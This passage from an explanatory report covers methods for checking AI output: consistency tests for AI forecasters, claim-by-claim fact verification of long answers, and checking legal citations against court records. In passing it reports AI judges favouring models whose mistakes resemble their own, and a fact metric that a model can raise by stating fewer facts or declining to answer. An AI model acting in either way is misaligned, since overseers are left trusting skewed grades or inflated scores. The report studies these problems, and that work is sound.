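Real forecasts almost never fit these equations exactly, so the tester needs a measure of how badly they fail. Paleka and colleagues use arbitrage, which means trading on inconsistent prices for a guaranteed profit. They treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. A trader may move the price of a statement from p to a new price r, and earns ln(r/p) dollars if the statement proves true or ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it proves false. Either amount can be negative. If the forecasts are inconsistent, the trader can choose new prices that guarantee a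 profit, and the largest profit the trader can guarantee is the size of the violation.

For negation, let a be the forecast for P and b the forecast for "not P". The violation is then

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Take forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 110%. The square roots are √0.20 = 0.4472 and √0.30 = 0.5477, and their sum is 0.9949. The natural logarithm of 0.9949 is about −0.0051, so V is about 0.01, or one cent. The trader earns it by moving the price of P to 0.4495 and that of "not P" to 0.5505:

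- If P happens, the trader loses 10.65 cents on P and gains 11.67 cents on "not P".
- If P doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.62 cents on P and loses 8.61 cents on "not P".

The profit is about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, so this pair narrowly fails.

The measure gives larger violations for the same gap when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.10 less than 1, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large. This makes sense because forecasts of 1% and 11% for an event differ much more than forecasts of 40% and 50%.

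### Answering 50% to everything

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 knows nothing, yet has a negation violation of exactly zero, since √0.25 + √0.25 is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The conditional rule exposes this forecaster. If F(P) and F(Q given P) are both 0.5, then F(P and Q) must be 0.25, but the forecaster again answers 0.5. For this rule, with c standing for F(P) × F(Q given P) and d for F(P and Q),

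V = −2 ln(√(cd) + √((1 − c)(1 − d))).

With c = 0.25 and d = 0.5, the square roots are 0.3536 and 0.6124, and V is about 0.07, seven times the limit.

Using all ten rules therefore excludes this form of ignorance, but a forecaster can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Someone who is certain of one detailed but false story about the future can assign probability 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else. These forecasts are consistent, just as a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question passes a paraphrase test.

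### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the forecasters' training data ended and had known outcomes by September 2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets, such as a question and its negation, and the forecasters answered each question separately.

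The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. They then calculated how strongly each rule's average violation correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A high positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also the more accurate ones. These are the results for some of the rules, using the arbitrage measure:

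| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule was a good guide to accuracy, and several others were nearly useless. On the news questions, the three rules that the 50% forecaster fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. One likely reason is that a forecaster can satisfy the other seven by hedging, so passing them doesn't show whether it is knowledgeable or just cautious. The pattern is weaker on the other question set, where the "but" rule had a correlation of only 0.20.

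These figures come from a small sample. The study tested 15 forecasters, several of them variants of the same model, and left out any that scored worse than 0.25. With 14 forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. The correlation of 0.92 is more certain, but it is the only one above 0.9 among the 40 that Paleka and colleagues report for individual rules.

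Part of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the first question set and 0.38 on the second. Violations of the ten rules combined correlated with the Brier score only slightly more strongly under the arbitrage measure. The correlations were clearly stronger, at 0.85 and 0.66, under an alternative measure that compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling.

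A consistency check gives an immediate result. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which testers could use years before anyone knew the outcomes. Checking a forecast against its negation takes one more forecast, so it requires about as much work as the original forecast, plus the work of writing and verifying the second question.

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

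If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. The trader's new prices from the arbitrage calculation can serve as corrected forecasts. In the example above, 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.4495 and 0.5505. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model the original question and related ones, does this calculation on the answers, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

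One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines the first two forecasts to get about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two to get about 0.65 for the paraphrase, so these still differ. The researchers therefore applied some corrections repeatedly, feeding the corrected forecasts back into the program.

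The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. For expected evidence, each round used a new related question. Without repair, GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.185 and its average violation of the conditional rule was 0.062.

| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule | Violation of the conditional rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
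| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the rule it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. Repairing negation more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The repairs based on paraphrases and expected evidence improved the Brier score a little, possibly because they average several forecasts, which cancels out some random error.

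The arbitrage calculation treats all the forecasts in a set as equally trustworthy. If a model forecasts an event well but misreads the negated question, the correction makes the good forecast worse. GPT-3.5-turbo often misread negated questions in the 2023 tests, sometimes overlooking the word "not".

Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations of negation fell from 11% to 3%, but violations rose from 13% to 17% for paraphrases and from 59% to 69% for Bayes' rule. A developer who trains a model to pass one check may therefore make that check less informative without improving the model.

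Using more rules makes this harder to do but also costs more. One correction with all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question, or about two cents with GPT-4o-mini. Repeating it to a depth of four would take 49⁴ (nearly six million) calls and cost about $2,500 per question.

### Newer forecasters

Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a by-product. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. The training rewarded correct answers and realistic probabilities, and gave no reward for consistency. The trained model made better forecasts, and on the 2028 questions its average arbitrage violation over the ten rules fell by 15%. (The paper's main text claims 44%, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

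The improvement was uneven. Violations of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. Results on the conditional rule, the best guide to accuracy in the 2024 study, improved by 15%, and results on its chained version by only 3%. A tester who checked only negation would have concluded that training made the model worse.

Models seem to follow simple consistency rules much more reliably when related questions are asked together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes events from a prediction market and asks models for the probability of every listed outcome. For events where exactly one outcome can happen, the researchers checked whether the probabilities added up to about 1. All 21 models in this test passed more than 99% of the time. For nested outcomes, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 and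 one above $200,000, the models put the probabilities in the right order between 90% and 99.9% of the time.

High consistency again did not guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the best consistency score on mutually exclusive outcomes and put 98.7% of nested outcomes in the right order, but its Brier score was 0.303, the worst in the benchmark and worse than answering 0.5 to every question.

Even a newer model can break the same simple rules when it is asked the questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it about each possible outcome of an event on its own. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum was typically off by almost 0.5 (root mean squared error 0.47). The near-perfect results in Prophet Arena therefore probably depend on how its questions are asked.

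### Using the reasons behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues set out to make forecasts consistent without losing accuracy. They illustrate the difficulty with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger margin can't be more likely than the smaller one. The nearest consistent pair of forecasts is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

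Even in the second case, the correction reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.04 to 0.025. In general, moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts can't increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities. But it can make an individual forecast worse, which is a problem if somebody needs that one.

The forecaster's reasoning may show which number deserves more trust. The method of Yuan and colleagues therefore has three steps:

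1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: the opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of nested events.
2. GPT-5.1 answers each question separately and gives its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the answers and reasons together and produces a revised forecast for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model on questions whose outcomes were already known. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, to consistency and to staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. These are the changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

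| Method | Brier score | Violations of totals that must equal 1 | Violations of order among nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model reading answers and reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than a plain average of ten runs, so perfect consistency did not identify the best method. Without the reasons, the trained model improved the Brier score by much less, only 2.7%.

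This result is better than the 2024 repair in both respects, but the method's training used real outcomes, which arbitrage does not. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning how GPT-5.1 tends to go wrong rather than from consistency itself. The test also covered only the three kinds of relation that the training had rewarded. Yuan and colleagues did not include the conditional rule, which forecasts violated much more in 2024 after negation was repaired.

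## Long factual answers checked claim by claim

A biography or research report can contain dozens of factual claims, most of them true and a few false. Suppose a language model writes a biography of Clara Holt, an imaginary engineer, and 38 of its 40 claims are true. The model made up one of the false claims, that Holt won a medal in 1911. The other, that she designed a well-known valve, is a myth that many websites repeat. A colleague designed the valve. The biography also leaves out Holt's conviction for fraud.

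A tester who knows nothing about Holt can ask the same model again, ask other models, or search for evidence.

### Asking the same model again

A model usually repeats a fact it has learned well, while details it makes up tend to vary from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to check text without an outside source. It generates 20 more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with each new answer. In the most accurate version, a language model decides whether the new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 5 of the new biographies support the sentence about Holt's medal, 13 don't and 2 are unclear, its score is (13 + 2 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.7.

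Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, in which they had labelled all 1,908 sentences. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The method scored 93% for finding inaccurate sentences, but random flags would have scored 73%, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. In a harder test, they left out passages that were invented from start to finish and used the method to find only the worst sentences in the rest. It scored 53%, compared with 30% for random flags. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the subject's Wikipedia article, instead of with new samples, raised the score to 65%.

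The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 extra passages takes about 160 comparisons per passage. Four extra passages worked nearly as well as 20 for ranking whole passages by accuracy.

The method can also flag a true sentence because the other samples don't mention it. For example, one biography of Holt may describe her family while another describes her career. A single sentence may also mix true and false details, so *FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares individual facts instead of whole sentences.

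Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided the problem of changing topics by asking direct questions. For each claim in a biography, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and another model groups the four answers (including the original claim) by meaning. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

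H = −(sum over groups of p × ln p).

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Here is the calculation for three claims about Holt:

| Question | Four answers | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Holt born? | "Leeds", "In Leeds", "Holt was born in Leeds", "Her birthplace was Leeds" | 1 | 0 |
| When did she win the medal? | "1911", "In 1911", "1908", "She never won it" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.04 |
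| Who designed the valve? | "Holt", "Clara Holt", "Holt did", "It was Holt" | 1 | 0 |

For the medal, the sum is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04. If the method compared wording instead of meaning, every row would have four different answers and an entropy of 1.39, so the check would be useless.

Grouping answers by meaning can be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998, but another of its answers gave only the year. Because "1998" doesn't imply "1 October 1998", the method put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

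Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For entropy based on wording, the figure was 69%. Those models were small or are now old, such as LLaMA 2. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, semantic entropy also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

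Sampling would probably catch the error about Holt's medal but not the one about the valve, because every sampled answer about the valve is the same. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects only arbitrary errors and doesn't help with mistakes a model has learned consistently.

### Asking other models

Another model may not have learned the valve myth, so the tester could ask several models. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and two studies from 2025 found that they often make the same ones. The missile-launch programs had the same common-mode failure.

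Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

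Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and both are wrong on 10%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, they agree on 76% of all questions (70% right and 6% wrong). An answer they agree on is then wrong 8% of the time, compared with 4.5% if they picked wrong options at random. The second model still helps because it disagrees with 70% of the first one's errors, but it agrees with the other 30%, which makes them look confirmed.

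Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Under Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When the key is wrong, two models that give the true answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this most often.

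Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far agreement between two models exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of them. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues also account for the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

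This similarity also affects models that grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge overrated both models and ranked the weaker one higher. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

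Both studies measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions, where the options may steer models toward the same mistake, whereas a biography has no list of options. Other models are unlikely to invent the same medal and year for Holt, so asking them would probably expose that error. But they may well repeat the valve myth, because they learned from many of the same websites.

### Splitting the answer and looking for evidence

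The tester can instead look for evidence outside the models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the reference supports. Holt's biography would score 38/40, or 95%, if the reference were complete and correct. Splitting the text is useful because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

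Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers to review AI-written biographies of 183 people. The early-2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Checking cost $4 per biography, or about 12 cents for each of the 35 or so facts in a typical ChatGPT answer. An automatic version estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but its verdicts on individual facts may be less accurate than that, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in the total.

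An unsupported fact may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the checkers had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, the checkers had to read the whole article to find the problem, often because the article left out something it should have mentioned if it were true. Three were mistakes by the checkers, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. In one case, Wikipedia was wrong. Its text credited a film with winning its director several debut awards, but its table listed only one.

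Legal citations can be checked against court records, but no single register holds the facts of people's lives, so SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web searches. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and decides whether it is relevant. It then runs up to five searches per claim and gives a verdict. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls to models and search engines per claim in *EAVer*. An answer with 40 claims could therefore take 520 calls, including 200 searches.

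A search-based checker would find no evidence of Holt's medal and correctly mark it as unsupported. But it would also mark a true detail as unsupported if nobody had put it online. For the valve, the verdict depends on which pages the search returns, and most of them repeat the myth.

### How accurate the verifiers are

Later systems were designed to search more efficiently. VeriScore skips statements that can't be verified, FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore collects evidence for whole sentences and judges all the claims together. EAVer, built by Zheng and colleagues, groups claims about the same person or thing. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search and can reuse the results for later claims.

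Zheng and colleagues compared these systems on 6,954 claims that people had labelled. The last column gives the share of unsupported claims that each system accepted as supported.

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% |
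| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 36% |

Even the best systems missed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The older prompt-based systems used GPT-4.1, so a newer model might improve them. But SAFE, despite its many searches, rejected no more of these claims than GPT-4.1 did alone. Search made a larger difference on a second set of claims. There, Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted 69% of the unsupported claims, while EAVer accepted 42%.

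A relevant search result can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He won the 1921 prize but received it in 1922, so relevant pages contain both years. EAVer was right on 85% of claims when its confidence was high and 80% when it was low, but only 67% when it was in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that obscure claims contain rare names and terms that make searches precise, while half-familiar claims lead to vague searches.

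A verifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss errors. One that accepted every claim about Holt would be 95% accurate but find neither error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studied how far imperfect verifiers can reduce the number of answers that people must label to estimate a model's accuracy. The saving depended on the verifier's detection rate, false-alarm rate and cost, and high accuracy did not guarantee one.

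Claims in research reports are harder to verify, even for experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many false claims. They did much better as auditors, deciding which side had the better case when AI agents disputed existing verdicts and supplied evidence. After four rounds, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

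The agent Huang and colleagues built for such reports reads the whole report for context, then retrieves documents and asks detailed questions about each. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. But the difficulty varies greatly with the kind of claim. *Peerify* (2026) tests verifiers on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, and none got more than 38% right on 300 claims labelled by hand. Picking at random from the four possible labels would have got about 25% right.

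Requiring a claim to pass two different checks can make acceptance much more reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tried to trace numbers in papers by AI research agents to the entries they were supposed to come from. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were right. When a conventional program also had to accept the claim, 51 of 52 were right. But those 51 were only 54% of the claims that could be traced, so people would still have to check nearly half of the traceable claims. The paper warns that failure to verify a claim is not evidence that it is false, and Min and colleagues' examples suggest the same.

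### True claims that mislead

Checking each claim separately can't reveal that the biography omits Holt's conviction. FActScore measures only the share of the stated facts that have support, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or declining to answer. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and those refusals didn't lower its score. FActScore also gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong criminal record.

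True claims can also give a false impression. For example, "Holt left the firm in March. Its new bridge collapsed in April" suggests that the firm failed without her, or that she left to avoid blame. Both sentences would pass a claim-by-claim check even if she had retired on a date set years earlier and never worked on the bridge. A tester could check for omissions against a list of what a good biography should contain, but that list is itself a reference that someone has to write.

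### One cent to write, eighteen cents to check

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, compared the cost of writing an article with the cost of checking it. They had seven models write deliberately false or misleading news articles, and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the articles with web searches. These are the average costs for four of the seven models:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Cost ratio |
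|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote it, so the ratio depends mainly on how much the article cost to write. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for searches, at 2.5 cents each. Checking an article by Sonnet 4.5 took between four and five searches on average. At the same price, SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost $2.67, and EAVer's three would cost about 8 cents.

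Verdicts on claims are cheap once the evidence has been found. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $15.19 for 2,708 verdicts by GPT-5.4 on claims from long medical answers, or about 0.6 cents each, not counting the cost of finding the evidence.

The cost figures in *VEX-Bench* are rough. Huang and colleagues measured the writing costs directly but estimated the checking costs from the agent's searches and transcript length. Honest articles may cost more or less to check than false ones. The agent could search only public web pages, so it left some claims unresolved, and the 18 cents is the cost of attempting a check, whether or not it produced an answer.

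### Checking five claims out of forty

Checkers who can't afford to verify everything may check a random sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much such a check reveals. If a text has n claims, f of them false, and the checker verifies b claims chosen at random, the chance of missing every error is

q = [(n − f)/n] × [(n − f − 1)/(n − 1)] × … × [(n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)].

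For Holt's biography, with 40 claims, two errors and five checks, this is

q = (38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36) = 0.763.

The check therefore finds at least one error only about 24% of the time. Adding 40 true claims to the biography would lower that to 12%, although the errors would be just as serious.

The earlier formula for the chance that a passed output is correct also applies to whole texts, with a detection rate of 1 − q and no false alarms. The next table assumes that half of all texts have no errors and the other half have two:

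| Claims in the text | Chance that five checks find an error | Chance that a pass is right | Checks needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 45% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 24% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 12% | 53% | 40 |

When a text has 80 claims, passing the check raises the chance that it has no errors from 50% to only 53%. But 94% of 80-claim texts pass, compared with 61% of ten-claim texts, so an editor who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved.

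The last column matters if publishing a faulty text does four times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good. The editor should then publish only if the text has at least a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, chance of being sound. Reaching 80% requires checking half the claims at every length in the table, so the work grows in proportion to the text's length. Five checks lose less of their value on longer texts if the number of errors also grows in proportion to length. When a fifth of the claims in each faulty text were false, the chance that a text that passed five checks was sound fell only from 82% for ten claims to 76% for 80.

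Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula with texts they had assembled from labelled claims. They assumed that the checker never makes a mistake, but real verifiers do. If a verifier recognizes a false claim only 64% of the time, about the best rate in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the chance of finding an error in Holt's biography with five checks falls from 24% to about 15%.

Checkers can improve on a random sample by choosing which claims to verify. The specialists in *DeepFact* concentrated on important and risky claims. A checker with semantic entropy scores for all 40 claims about Holt could start with the highest and would probably reach the medal claim within the first five. The valve claim would be near the bottom, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

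## Legal citations checked against court records

A lawyer who cites a court decision says exactly where to find it, whereas a reader who doubts a fact in a biography may have no obvious place to look it up. In the citation "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. The lawyer is relying on page 767. The brackets give the court (the Tenth Circuit) and the year.

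A language model can write a citation for a case that doesn't exist. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI citation errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support, and checking that the case exists would not catch that error.

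### Seven questions about a citation

A full check has to answer seven questions, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the volume and page |
| Does the name match? | Use the same lookup |
| Is the cited page right? | Read that page, in a copy with the official page numbers |
| Is the quotation exact? | Search the text of the decision |
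| Does the case support the claim? | Read the decision; lawyers sometimes disagree |
| Is it still good law? | Look it up in a citator, which lists how later decisions treated it, then read those decisions |
| Is the argument sound? | No lookup exists; the two sides dispute it and a judge decides |

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives examples of several of these errors from real filings. One litigant cited Graham v. Nyquist, which doesn't exist. A lawyer gave a case a database number that belonged to a different case. Another filing cited Chambers v. NASCO, a real Supreme Court decision, for a quotation that doesn't appear in it. In a defamation suit, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule it never discusses.

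### Inferring errors from contradictions

For questions such as what legal rule a case established (its holding), researchers had no list of correct answers to check a model's answers against. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) worked around this by asking a model the same question twice, with some randomness in its answers. They then used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other, in which case at least one had to be wrong. Four models from 2023 each failed this test on at least 63% of questions about a case's central holding.

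Dahl and colleagues treated the share of contradictions as a minimum for the model's error rate. Strictly, it is a minimum for the share of questions the model gets wrong at least once in two attempts. A model that is wrong at random 20% of the time would give one right and one wrong answer to 32% of questions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

In practice, the method's larger weakness was that it missed wrong answers the model repeated, as do other checks that query a model again. For example, when asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation had ended, although many cases go back to a lower court.

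Liu and colleagues later used the commercial database Westlaw to check by hand 300 of the answers about central holdings, each about a different case. The contradiction method had flagged 185 of them and passed 115. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 passed answers (63%) were wrong. The method caught between 55% and 72% of the 258 wrong answers, depending on how many correct ones it had flagged. These figures may not hold for the whole dataset, because Liu and colleagues deliberately oversampled answers that had passed.

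### Invented citations from eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University also measured how often models invent citations. They reconstructed 92 drafting requests from court filings that contained invented cases, and gave the requests to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. The researchers looked up the models' more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

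Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. The comparison ends with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover this year's models.

Checking can take more work even if the error rate falls, because newer models put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases, which are harder to verify. Liu and colleagues combined their own search with public trackers and found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the total was still growing.

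### Two agents as citation checkers

To test automatic checkers, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were the hand-checked answers about holdings. Agents that could search CourtListener and the web then checked 390 of the excerpts. These are the results for two of the agents:

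| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Average steps per excerpt | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Recall for invented citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall for mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall for wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall for altered quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall for misstated holdings | 83.2% | 66.4% |

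For every 100 errors in the excerpts, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20. GPT-5 is the better choice if a person will review every flag, and Claude Code is better if reviewers have little time. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors.

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. Most real briefs have a smaller share of errors, so precision would be lower on them. If one in 20 citations contained an error, and each agent raised false alarms on correct citations at the same rate as before, about 10% of GPT-5's flags and 34% of Claude Code's would be right.

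Wrong page numbers were hard to detect partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Some of the planted page errors were also small, such as page 511 instead of 514.

GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. The excerpts contain about 3.5 citations on average, so GPT-5 took between four and five steps per citation. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, which would take about 4,400 steps at that rate.

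The agents also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as writing "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe. Liu and colleagues had assumed the old briefs were correct, so they had to revise their answer key.

### Genuine cases missing from the database

If a lookup finds nothing, the case may be invented or the database may be incomplete. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%.

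Many of these citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, so CourtListener might have the decision but not list it under that number. For example, when GPT-5 could not find "2006 WL 644442", it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number, so it accepted the citation. Claude Code often looked for the decision's text instead, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its database number is right.

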